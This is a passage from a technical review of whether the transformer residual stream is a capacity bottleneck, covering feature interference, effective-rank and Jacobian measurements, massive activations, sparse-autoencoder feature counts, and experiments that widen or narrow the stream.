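Zhou suggests that this explains the noise in the middle of lists. If the stream has random noise of standard deviation σ in each direction, a reader that picks the nearest position picks the wrong one at least 2.3% of the time when neighbouring positions are 4σ apart, and at least 16% of the time when they are 2σ apart.

Recall can also fail when the model has found the right item. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on judging whether each letter in a series matches the letter *N* places earlier. All 15 got worse as *N* increased. Yet when a model missed a match at *N* = 2, the heads most important for the task had attended to the wrong place only 16% of the time.

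Gong then reduced the interference directly. The average activations for the 20 letters span 19 dimensions of the stream, and Gong halved what every earlier letter except the target contributed to those dimensions. This improved the models' ability to tell matches from non-matches in 42 of 43 cases, with a greater benefit in larger models. Removing a random 19-dimensional subspace had no effect, and sharpening the attention of the most important heads helped only slightly.

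This is causal evidence that interference limits what pretrained models of up to 14 billion weights can do. The interference arises because attention heads bring content from several letters into one vector, where the letters share the same dimensions. The evidence does not point to a shortage of width, because twenty letters span at most 19 dimensions around their average in a stream of any width.

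Limited width itself does cause errors in small models. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes networks that had to memorise 16 facts about each of 4,096 subjects with a width of 24 to 48. Between 84% and 89% of their errors were mix-ups of the kinds the theory predicted, such as answering a different question about the right subject or giving the answer for a subject stored nearby. Nobody has tested whether large language models confuse facts for the same reason.

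### Possible connections and actual traffic

The communication map lists connections that the weights permit, but, as Wang notes, it does not show whether a model uses them on any particular text. A neuron may be inactive, and a head may attend to tokens where the relevant signal is absent. The coupling coefficient also does not measure size, so doubling a head's output matrix doubles everything the head writes but leaves *C* unchanged. In the one-layer transformer described earlier, the largest direct weight from "IN" had almost no effect on predictions, and the map would not show this.

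Some checks show that the couplings matter when the model runs. Wired neurons in GPT-2 small have activations with a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Wang also grouped the heads of GPT-2 small by their strongest couplings. One group of 30 included the five heads best known for copying. Replacing that group's outputs with their averages removed 95% of the model's copying, compared with 2% for random groups matched by layer.

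Neuron couplings were less informative. Replacing the outputs of the 100 neurons most strongly coupled to the inputs of the five copying heads destroyed less than 1% of copying, and it took 1,000 neurons to destroy 20%. Copying depends mainly on heads, so this is a hard test for neurons, but it shows that a single component can have a high coupling score and little effect.

The weights also cannot show how many signals are in the stream at once, and the harm from overlapping directions depends on that number.

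## How much of the stream do activations occupy?

The weights show which directions the components can use. To measure how much of the stream a model fills in practice, researchers run it on text, record vectors from the stream and estimate how many dimensions they occupy. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose width is 4,096, the estimates range from about 7 to about 3,600 dimensions. They differ mostly because researchers use different formulas and apply them to different things.

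### Variance over ten million tokens

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, recorded 10 million vectors each of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the stream itself in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the average vector and applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and a singular value σ for each. Apart from a common factor, σ is the standard deviation of the vectors along that direction. They then calculated

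$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If the vectors vary equally in all *d* directions, this gives *d*. If they vary in only one, it gives 1.

Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the width, while MLP outputs and the residual stream reached about 90%. Results for the middle layers of other models vary more.

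| Model and text | Width | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mixed English | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |

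Attention outputs occupy less of the stream partly because the output matrix compresses what the heads produce. If a layer's heads write to overlapping subspaces, that also leaves part of the stream unused.

The rank limit of two stream widths per layer lowers the oversubscription ratio of Llama 3.1 8B from 144 to 64. If every layer resembled the middle one, the measured effective ranks would lower it further, to about 48. Each layer still writes to most of the stream, so the layers cannot each use a separate part of it.

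The weaker directions also matter to the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from only their strongest directions. To recover 99% of the performance lost when the vectors are set to zero, they needed 39% of the directions for attention outputs and 97% for the stream.

In Qwen3-4B, the stream has a lower effective rank than either of the outputs that feed into it. This can happen when a few directions in the stream grow much larger than the rest.

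### One very long vector

The first token of a text often has an extremely long vector in the middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the vector's length jumped by factors of 1,000 to 10,000 in six models. Researchers call such values massive activations.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one such vector can make the whole stream look almost one-dimensional. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's vector, *R* the total squared length of all the others, and α the share of *R* that lies along the first vector's direction. The largest singular value then satisfies

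$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to each other. The first vector has length 100 and the others have length 1. Then *M* is 10,000, *R* is 999 and α is 0, so one direction holds 91% of the total squared length. One singular value is 100 and the other 999 are 1. Common measures of dimension give very different results for this text.

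| Measure | Formula | With the first token | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank from σ | formula above | 723 | 999 |
| Effective rank from σ² | formula above, with $p_k = \sigma_k^2/\sum_j \sigma_j^2$ | 2.5 | 999 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum_k \sigma_k^2)^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^4$ | 1.2 | 999 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_k \sigma_k^2 / \sigma_1^2$ | 1.1 | 999 |
| Directions holding 90% of the squared length | count | 1 | 900 |

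Wang and colleagues used σ instead of σ² and dropped vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, and both choices raise the result. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) instead counted the directions needed to hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2 after block 3, and found 2 out of 768.

Massive activations have a function, but they do not depend on what the text is about. Attention heads with no useful information to move put most of their attention on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the stream. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first MLP of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token, the length of that token's vector stayed within twice that of the others, and the entropy of the σ² shares stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02.

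A single coordinate that is large on many tokens can also distort the figures. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed that one to five coordinates drive the variation in cosine similarity between tokens in the later layers of several models. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) measured a variance of about 3,512 in the largest such coordinate of GPT-2 after further training, compared with about 5 in BERT. Rotating the stream would spread the outlier over many coordinates, but the effective rank would stay distorted because the singular values would not change.

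GPT-2 small predicts text much worse when only the high-variance directions of its activations are kept. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found a participation ratio of 1.4 in the model's final layer. Keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions raised perplexity from 29 to 269, a 2.2-nat increase in loss. Pushing activations along the eight highest-variance directions changed the output only about a fifth as much as pushing them along eight random ones.

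Variance measures how widely the activations spread along a direction, but the direction's effect on the output also depends on how strongly the later layers respond to it. A direction with a standard deviation of 100 and a response of 0.01 per unit has the same effect as one with a standard deviation of 1 and a response of 1 per unit.

### Growth with depth

The stream vector also gets longer from layer to layer. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the squared length grows by 1 per layer, so the length after *l* layers is √*l*. The 100th layer would then turn the stream by only about 6°. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that this growth weakens the influence of later layers.

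Activation length often grows faster in trained models. Ferrando and colleagues summarise earlier findings that it increases exponentially with depth in several models, and that the matrices writing to the stream grow at a similar rate. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured increases of 4.3 times in GPT-2 small, 1.5 times in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 times in Qwen3-8B over the layers it analyzed.

Because layers normalise the stream before reading it, a contribution of fixed size becomes weaker as the stream grows. In GPT-2 small, a signal from an early layer would reach a late layer at less than a quarter of its original strength unless another layer reinforced it. Uniform growth does not change a layer's effective rank, since it multiplies every singular value by the same factor. But if a researcher pools vectors from several layers, the longer vectors from late layers dominate the variance, as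 the first token did in the example.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the ratio of each layer's output length to the stream's length in Llama 3.1 70B. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. In much of the first half, the outputs pointed partly against the stream, which suggests that layers were removing earlier content.

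In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a more specific kind of removal in five of seven model families. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016. If two neighbouring outputs have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The effect was absent at the start of training and grew as training went on. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show it.

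This is better evidence of deletion than the hints Elhage and colleagues had in 2021. It also means some of the content in the stream at any layer will soon be deleted, so a measurement at one layer overstates how much the model keeps for much later layers.

### Sensitivity to small changes

Another approach is to find which changes to the stream would affect later computation. The Jacobian of a layer is a *d* × *d* matrix that gives how much each output number changes per unit change in each input number, for very small changes. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how a small change to the first layer's input affects the last layer's output.

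In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed these tables for three models on 1,000 passages of text and applied the effective-rank formula with σ² to the product. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 out of 4,096 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In Gemma 4 E4B, it was 5.9 for all 42 layers together.

Comparing checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B separates the effects of training from those of the architecture. Before training, the last layer alone had an effective rank of about 4,006 and the full product about 326. After training, the full product's effective rank was about 42, roughly an eighth of its untrained value.

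Training probably contributes more than these figures suggest. For Llama, and for the products in OLMo, Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values, so the effective rank could not exceed 512. The values 326 and 436 are close to that cap, so the true values may be much higher. The cap has little effect on 42 and 6.7.

They also tested what in the trained layers causes the narrowing. A Schur decomposition splits each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remainder through which some directions feed into others. Removing the remainder raised the effective rank of Llama's product from 7.1 to 45. Replacing it with random numbers of the same total size raised the rank to 216. The narrowing therefore depends on the structure that training produced, not only on how strongly each layer stretches the stream.

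A different linearisation gives a similar result. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) found that stable rank fell steadily as more layers were included in the product.

### Whether seven directions limit the features

The measurement does not support Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that the bottleneck limits how many independent features one run of the model can carry from the embedding to the output scores.

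One problem is that effective rank can be much lower than the actual rank. Suppose a series of layers multiplies one direction by 100 and passes 999 others through unchanged. Its effective rank is 2.5, as in the table above, but all 1,000 numbers arrive intact. A later layer can recover the weaker ones as long as the computation is precise enough.

The Jacobian also describes only the effect of very small changes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that the stream divides into regions where small changes barely affect the output, but crossing a boundary between regions can change it sharply. Similarly, a neuron that outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it has a slope of zero on both sides, yet its output shows which side the input is on. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) found that this resistance to small changes depends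 on their direction, so low sensitivity may mean that the network is actively protecting a signal.

The product also gives no limit on features that later layers compute, because it starts at the first layer. It leaves out everything that attention brings in from other tokens, because Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on a single isolated token. Even seven dimensions could hold more than seven features if the features were rare enough.

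The most sensitive directions may also change from token to token. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in the stream. It found effective dimensions of 23 to 47 in four models, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the width, and the sensitive subspace depended on the context. *Variance Is Not Importance* found that sensitivity in GPT-2 was about equal across all 768 dimensions when averaged over tokens, which would be expected if each token has a narrow set of sensitive directions and the sets differ.

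Some directions seem to matter more than others across many contexts. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) averaged the Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to the final layer, and its singular values fell rapidly. However, averaging can contribute to this drop, because effects that are positive in one context and negative in another cancel.

The small effective ranks are therefore good evidence that a few directions dominate the response to a small change on any one token, but poor evidence about how many features the stream carries.

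### Head size and occupancy

Models with the same number of output dimensions can fill the stream to different degrees. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained three models with 0.6 billion weights that differed only in the number and size of heads in their full-attention layers. These layers had 16 heads of 128 dimensions, 8 of 256 or 4 of 512. Each version has 2,048 head output dimensions per full-attention layer, so their oversubscription ratios are equal.

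Tokui and colleagues measured the effective rank of the stream on texts of about 32,000 tokens, using σ as Wang and colleagues did. They averaged the singular values over 300 texts and three training runs before applying the formula. Wider heads generally gave a higher effective rank, especially in layers 7 to 19. The difference was present before the models trained on long texts and remained when the attention matrices stayed fixed during that training.

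The models had similar training losses but differed in their ability to find information in long texts. On 13 tasks, models with heads of 128, 256 and 512 dimensions averaged 31, 35 and 41. Scores varied by about 4 to 8 points between training runs, so the gaps between neighbouring sizes are uncertain. Models with 3 billion weights scored 36, 37 and 51, from one run each.

This doesn't show that a fuller stream improves retrieval, because wider heads also give each query and key more dimensions for picking out the right token. A model with 512-dimensional queries and keys but 128-dimensional values still scored 38, while one with 128-dimensional queries and keys and 512-dimensional values scored only 31. The higher effective rank may be a side effect of widening the heads.

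### Counting features with dictionaries

Effective rank cannot exceed the width of the stream, so it cannot measure how many features are in superposition. Researchers instead use dictionaries, the sets of directions that sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn. Anthropic's transcoders have tens of millions of features, thousands of times the width of any current stream.

Developers choose the size of a dictionary before training, but the number of features that end up in use depends on further choices. Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 1 million features on attention outputs in Llama 3.1 8B, and 87% of the features were never active in 10 million tokens. When they started the feature directions inside the subspace that the outputs occupy and changed the training algorithm, fewer than 1% were inactive. The same layer thus appeared to have about 130,000 features with the first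 method and nearly 1 million with the second.

The number of features active per token also affects how much of the dictionary is used. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on the residual stream in the middle layer. With 32 active features per token, 46% of the dictionary was never used, compared with 0.1% with 128.

Even the dictionary entries in use may not match the model's features one to one. Shi and colleagues describe splitting, in which several entries cover a single feature of the model. A larger dictionary might have separate entries for French news and French poetry where the model has only "French". Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and others with autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, so a high score does not show that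 a dictionary has found the model's features.

Separate training runs can also produce different dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that one direction held 93–94% of the variance at two layers of Pythia-1.4B. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 14% of their top 50 features at one layer and 8% at the other. When that direction bypassed the autoencoder, the overlap rose to 68% and 92%. Much of the disagreement therefore came from this dominant direction rather than from ambiguity in the features.

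### How many features are active

Researchers usually also choose the number of features active per token, *k*. Wang and colleagues set it to 50 for most of their dictionaries, and Patrawala and colleagues say it is usually below 500.

A dictionary that matched the model's features exactly would leave no error once *k*, the number of active features, was large enough. At *k* = 50, Wang and colleagues' best method left about a third of the variation in attention outputs unexplained (a normalised squared error of 0.32). Raising *k* from 40 to 80 lowered the error gradually from 0.34 to 0.27, with no sudden drop that would identify a true *k*. The remaining error could come from many weak features, structure that is not a sum of directions, or noise.

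We can apply the earlier estimate of interference, √(*k*/*d*), to these values of *k*, assuming equally strong features with random directions. For Llama 3.1 8B with 50 active features, it gives √(50/4,096) = 0.11. Using the stream's effective rank of 3,611 at that layer instead of its width raises this only to 0.12. With 500 active features and the full width, the estimate is 0.35.

If the dictionary misses a third of the variance, and the missing part also points in random directions, the total squared strength is 1.5 times what the 50 features account for. The noise then rises by a factor of √1.5, to 0.135. As before, suppose a reader treats a feature of strength 1 as active when its reading is above 0.5.

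| Active features | Typical noise | False alarms among 32,768 features | False alarms among 10 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 50, plus an unexplained third | 0.135 | 4 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 2,500 | 760,000 |

Reading features from the same 4,096 dimensions can be nearly error-free or nearly impossible, depending on *k*, which the dictionaries do not determine. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more active features.

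### A stream that is full, narrow and crowded

In the earlier example, a stream of width 4,096 stores a million features along random directions, and 50 of them are active on each token at strength 1.

Across many tokens, the vectors in this stream vary almost equally in every direction. Their effective rank is above 99.9% of the width, even though each token uses only 50 of the million features.

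Suppose that, on a given token, the later layers amplify seven of the active features 100-fold and pass everything else through unchanged. The Jacobian of those layers then has about seven singular values near 100 and 4,089 equal to 1, so its effective rank, calculated from σ², is about 12. On another token, where other features are active, the layers amplify a different seven.

This stream would look full in a variance measurement but narrow in a Jacobian. Both figures would be about the same whether the stream stored 100,000 features or 100 million.

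## What happens when the stream is widened or narrowed

Researchers can test whether the residual stream is a bottleneck by changing its width and training the model again. If it is, a wider stream should lower the loss and a narrower one should raise it. Measurements on a model that is already trained show how it uses its stream, but not whether it would predict text better with a wider one.

The effect of stream width is hard to isolate in an ordinary transformer, because widening the stream also enlarges the layers. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, calculated that doubling the width of GPT-2 medium doubles its parameters and raises its computation by about 94%, even if nothing else changes. Several newer designs change the size of the stream while leaving the layers almost unchanged.

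### Replacing the vector with a matrix

Mak and Flanigan keep a matrix for each token instead of a vector. It has 64 columns, because a GPT-2 head outputs 64 numbers, and an adjustable number of rows. Each head has a short list of row weights *w*, one per row, and adds its output *x* to every row in proportion to those weights. Another head reads by summing the rows with its own weights *r*. If two heads have written $x_1$ and $x_2$ with row weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the reader gets

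$$(r\cdot w_1)\,x_1 + (r\cdot w_2)\,x_2$$

A later layer that reads the stream with row weights *r* gets the first output alone if *r* is at right angles to $w_2$, the row weights of the second output. Widening the stream adds rows, which leaves more room for row weights that do not overlap.

A head in GPT-2 small has 196,608 weights in its four matrices. The corresponding head in the new design has four lists of row weights, totaling 48 numbers for a stream of 768 (12 rows) and 256 for a stream of 4,096 (64 rows). Each MLP keeps its usual matrices, reads 12 vectors of 64 numbers, joins them into an input of 768, and splits its output in the same way. Doubling the stream therefore adds less than 1% to the parameters and the computation.

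Mak and Flanigan trained six models with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, varying only the size of the residual stream, which held 384, 768, 1,536, 2,048, 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. The oversubscription ratio fell from 120 in the smallest stream to 11 in the largest. Each increase in size lowered the loss on new text. The 4,096-number model reached the 768-number model's final loss with 25% fewer training tokens and 23% fewer floating-point operations (FLOPs).

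The matrix format alone barely changed the training loss. With a stream of 768 numbers, the new design reached 3.42 and a standard transformer reached 3.43. The unembedding also reads only 768 numbers whatever the size of the stream, so the gain from a larger stream must come from what the layers pass to one another.

In the most quoted comparison, a standard transformer with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium (a width of 1,024 and 405 million parameters) reached a loss of 3.03 after training on 6 billion tokens. A matrix model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers reached the same loss with 58% fewer FLOPs, 25% fewer parameters and 41% fewer tokens.

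Only part of this saving can come from the wider stream. Replacing the heads' matrices with row weights reduces the number of parameters and cuts the computation per token by 28%. The 58% saving in computation combines that cut with the 41% fewer tokens (0.72 × 0.59 ≈ 0.42), so the token saving is the relevant figure for the stream. After both models had trained on all 6 billion tokens, the matrix model's loss was 2.91, 0.12 lower than the other model's.

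The matrix model was slower, at 7.2 seconds per training step against 4.1. It took 4% longer to reach the same loss and 77% longer to finish the full run. Mak and Flanigan give 43% for the full run because they divide the difference by the longer time. They expect an implementation designed for the hardware to be much faster.

### Other reasons the matrix model might improve

A larger stream may also make training easier. Networks train best when each step roughly preserves the variance of the signals that pass through it. Mak and Flanigan calculated how the variance changes at the start of training for GPT-2 medium's dimensions. In the standard transformer, reading into the attention block halves the variance, and writing from the MLP multiplies it by 1.6. In the matrix model, these factors are 1.14 and 1, but writing from the attention block is worse, at 0.4 instead of 1. The formulas for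 these factors include the number of rows, so the experiment that varied only the stream's size also changed how well signals propagated.

The design also limits what its heads can read. A matrix head can only scale another head's whole output up or down, while an ordinary head can select any 64 directions of the stream, including a few of the directions another head wrote along. In the model with 12 rows, each of the 12 layers makes 24 writes, so 288 sets of row weights share 12 dimensions. Extra rows ease a restriction that ordinary heads do not have, so the same increase might help a standard transformer less.

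### Several parallel streams

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, widen the stream by keeping *n* copies of it. For each token the model holds a matrix *X* with *n* rows, one for each stream, and *d* columns. A layer $F_l$ updates it by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

$A_l$ holds *n* weights that combine the streams into a single input of *d* numbers, so the layer keeps its usual size. $C_l$ holds *n* weights that set how much of the layer's output goes to each stream. $B_l$ is an *n* × *n* matrix that mixes the streams. The model computes all three partly from the streams themselves, so they differ from token to token.

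This also stores a matrix per token, but with a few long rows instead of the many short ones Mak and Flanigan use. Everything in a layer shares one set of row weights, whereas each head in the matrix transformer has its own.

The mixing matrices can greatly amplify signals in deep models, because a signal from an early layer passes through every later matrix. If each mixing step enlarged a signal by 10%, 84 steps would enlarge it 3,000-fold. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured peak gains of about that size in a model with 27 billion parameters, whose loss suddenly rose around step 12,000. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot amplify the signal. They enforce this rule approximately by rescaling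 the rows and columns 20 times, which reduced the largest gain to about 1.6.

Averaging limits how much the extra streams can store. If each of two streams keeps 90% of its own content at every step and takes 10% of the other's, their sum stays the same but their difference shrinks by 20% per step. After 20 steps, about 1% of the difference remains. Two streams can therefore carry different information over many layers only if they mix very little.

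Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek trained mixture-of-experts models with four streams. At 27 billion parameters, the training loss was 0.021 lower than with one stream in the same model. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 63.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 46.7% to 53.8% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Training took 6.7% longer. The improvement in loss shrank only slightly as the model grew from 3 to 27 billion parameters.

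DeepSeek then used mHC in its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), both versions have four streams, with 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers per token in V4-Flash and 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 in V4-Pro. On any one token, V4-Pro has 183 active neurons per dimension of a single stream, or 46 per dimension of all four combined. DeepSeek also changed the attention mechanism, the optimiser and the training data, so comparing V4 with its earlier models does not show how much the extra streams contributed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor with a variant called Single-Pass mHC.

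### Do models use the extra streams?

In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) examined small language models with four streams, trained with a lightweight version of mHC. One stream supplied most of each layer's input, received most of its output and grew much longer than the others in the deeper layers. They also trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that use one dictionary for all four streams. From layer 4 onward, most of the dictionary's features were strongest in that stream.

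The streams mixed noticeably in the earliest layers and hardly at all later. Alimaskina and colleagues then trained models in which only every sixth mixing matrix could differ from the identity. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, improved from 26.2 to 25.9 in the medium-sized model and stayed at 24.5 in the large one. But perplexity was 8% higher on one of the large model's four test sets.

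This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, who attributed most of the gain to mixing. In their test of the unconstrained version, learned mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022. Adding learned reading from the streams brought the reduction to 0.025, and adding learned writing to them brought it to 0.027. But they added the parts in only one order, so learned reading and writing might have achieved nearly as much without mixing, and Alimaskina and colleagues kept both. The two teams also used very different models.

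If a model with four streams behaves much like a model with one, its lower loss is weak evidence that it needed the extra capacity. The gain might instead come from the weights in *A*, *B* and *C*, which let each layer adjust how strongly it reads earlier layers' outputs. An ordinary stream does not allow this.

However, models may benefit from extra streams when they learn to use them. The four streams begin as identical copies, so only small accidents of training determine what each one does. Alimaskina and colleagues multiplied each copy by its own learned numbers, which started out slightly different for each copy. The stream lengths became more even, and perplexity fell from 26.2 to 25.7 in the medium model and from 24.5 to 24.3 in the large one. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) goes further by training different streams for different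 objectives.

### Narrowing the stream to save network traffic

The best tests of a narrower stream come from engineers trying to reduce the data sent between machines. Developers often split a large model's layers across several machines (pipeline parallelism), and each machine must send every token's stream vector to the next. With a stream width of 4,096, a text of 1,024 tokens requires sending 8 MiB between each pair of neighbouring machines, and training sends the same amount back as gradients. These transfers are easy inside a data centre but very slow over home internet connections.

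*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025) reduced the traffic between machines by restricting what the layers can write to the stream. In a model with a width of 4,096, every attention block and MLP except those in the last layer writes into the same 40-dimensional subspace, which drifts slowly during training. Each machine also holds a copy of a fixed table with one full-width vector per vocabulary token. A machine can then rebuild the stream exactly for each token using only the 40 numbers, the token's identity and its position.

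The narrowing therefore applies throughout the model, not only at the boundaries between machines. The attention heads in seven layers together output 28,672 numbers per token, 717 times the number of dimensions in the subspace, before counting any neurons.

Restricting the residual stream did not measurably hurt the models. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a 640-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens, with and without the restriction. On C4, a collection of web text, the restricted model had a perplexity of 12.53 and the ordinary one 12.61, a difference in loss of 0.006 in favour of the restricted model. On a collection of books, the perplexities were 12.67 and 12.79. A restricted model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, spread over four regions of the world, trained as fast as an ordinary model in one data centre.

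The fixed table matters to this result, because performance suffered when Ramasinghe and colleagues confined the token embeddings to the subspace as well. Forty dimensions were enough to hold what the layers added, but not enough to hold the current token's identity as well.

*ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) removed even that extra channel. Its model has 2 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and 8 blocks. After every block but the last, a small network compresses the stream to 32 numbers, and another expands it back to 4,096 on the next machine. The usual shortcut past the blocks carries only the first 32 coordinates, and the model fills the other 4,064 with zeros. Everything that passes from one block to the next, including the token's identity, has to fit into those 32 numbers.

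After training on 26 billion tokens of C4, the model had a perplexity of 21.77, compared with 21.75 for the uncompressed baseline. A version with 40 numbers reached 21.60.

| Design | Model | Numbers passed on per token | Where the change applies | Loss compared with a standard stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual Matrix Transformer | 305 million parameters (baseline 405 million) | 4,096 instead of 1,024 | Every layer | 0.12 lower |
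| mHC | 27 billion | 4 times the width | Every layer | 0.021 lower |
| Subspace Networks | 640 million | 40, plus a fixed vector for the token | Every layer but the last | 0.006 lower |
| Residual Bottleneck Model | 2 billion | 32 instead of 4,096 | Seven boundaries between eight blocks | 0.001 higher |

### The optimiser changes the comparison

Aboudib and colleagues trained the compressed models with the Muon optimiser and the baseline with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights. They found that an uncompressed model trained faster with Muon than with AdamW. The gap of 0.001 is therefore between a narrow-stream model trained with the better optimiser and a wide-stream model trained with AdamW.

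Some of their other runs use the same optimiser, AdamW, for every model. After 12 hours of training, the baseline had a loss of 3.86 and the 32-number model 4.05, although the compressed model had processed slightly more tokens. At this early stage, compression raised the loss by about 0.2 nats. The 40-number model did worse still, at 4.10, which suggests that differences of 0.05 in these runs mean little. The long runs do not show how much of this increase remains, because they have no baseline trained with Muon.

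Ramasinghe and colleagues chose AdamW for the baseline because models trained with it are easier to compress and because earlier work had used it. Under AdamW, the matrices that write to the stream come to rely on a few strong directions, and their method is designed around this. Muon keeps the strengths of the directions more even. DeepSeek trained most of V4's weights with Muon, so evidence from AdamW models may overstate how easily current large models would compress.

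### Spare capacity or adaptation

Ordinary networks do not work well under this kind of compression. Ramasinghe and colleagues applied three standard compression methods to the vectors of an ordinary model during training: keeping only the largest numbers, projecting to fewer dimensions, and rounding. Training failed at a compression factor of 100. In trained models, Wang and colleagues needed 97% of the stream's directions to recover nearly all of the performance.

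A model with 4,096 dimensions spreads its signals over most of them, but a model that has only 40 from the start learns to work with those. The number of dimensions a model uses is therefore a poor guide to how many it needs. A stream whose effective rank is 90% of its width could be that full only because nothing in training discouraged the layers from using the extra dimensions.

The small effect of compression on performance is also evidence about the number of active features. With 50 active features of strength 1 in random directions, a 40-dimensional stream would have a typical noise of √(50/40) ≈ 1.1, more than the signal. Keeping the noise at a quarter of the signal would allow only two or three active features. So either the layers of these models pass on very few features per token, or the features do not point in random directions. The decoding networks of Aboudib and colleagues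 are nonlinear and could separate more features than a single dot product can, but the layers in Subspace Networks read the stream with ordinary dot products.

The result is also evidence about why loss in ordinary language models falls roughly as 1/width. If crowding in the middle of the model caused that pattern, narrowing the stream a hundredfold should have raised the loss sharply. Both narrow designs keep the layers' matrices and the final vector at full width, so the pattern could still come from the size of those matrices or from the output matrix, as Liu and colleagues proposed.

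Tests of narrowing have covered only fairly small models with short training. Aboudib and colleagues' baseline had a perplexity of 21.75 on C4 after 26 billion tokens, while Ramasinghe and colleagues' much smaller model reached 12.61 on the same collection after 12 billion. Differences in the tokenizer may account for part of the gap, but a weak model may also have less information to pass between layers. A larger model with more to pass might need more dimensions.

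### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The widening and narrowing tests conflict if both are taken at face value. In Mak and Flanigan's models with 768-wide layers, the loss kept falling as the stream widened to 4,096 numbers, while other models with 4,096-wide layers did as well with a stream of 40. A wider stream may make training easier, which would explain the first result even if the narrower streams had enough room. If so, the gain should shrink when every model trains until its loss levels off, or when the initial weights are rescaled so that signals start with the same variance at every stream size.

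If the stream is instead short of room, its useful size should grow with the number of components writing to it. Mak and Flanigan varied only the stream size, but the matrix transformer also allows the number of neurons to vary independently. Researchers could double the neurons in each layer, repeat the experiment with six stream sizes, and see whether the loss levels off at a larger stream.

Researchers can test which streams matter in a trained model with parallel streams. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) released an open mHC model with 780 million parameters and a method that disables streams while the model runs, then tries to restore its performance. The method can distinguish streams that duplicate one another from streams that the model barely uses. If the model's four streams turned out to be near copies, extra storage could not explain a lower loss.

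The missing experiment for narrow streams would vary the width from 32 to 4,096 while keeping the optimiser, layers and training data the same, then repeat this for larger models. If the loss is level over most of that range at every model size, ordinary streams have plenty of spare capacity. If the narrowest width that matches the full stream rises steadily with model size, the stream could still become a bottleneck in models much larger than those tested.

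## Neuron-level studies and where the compression takes place

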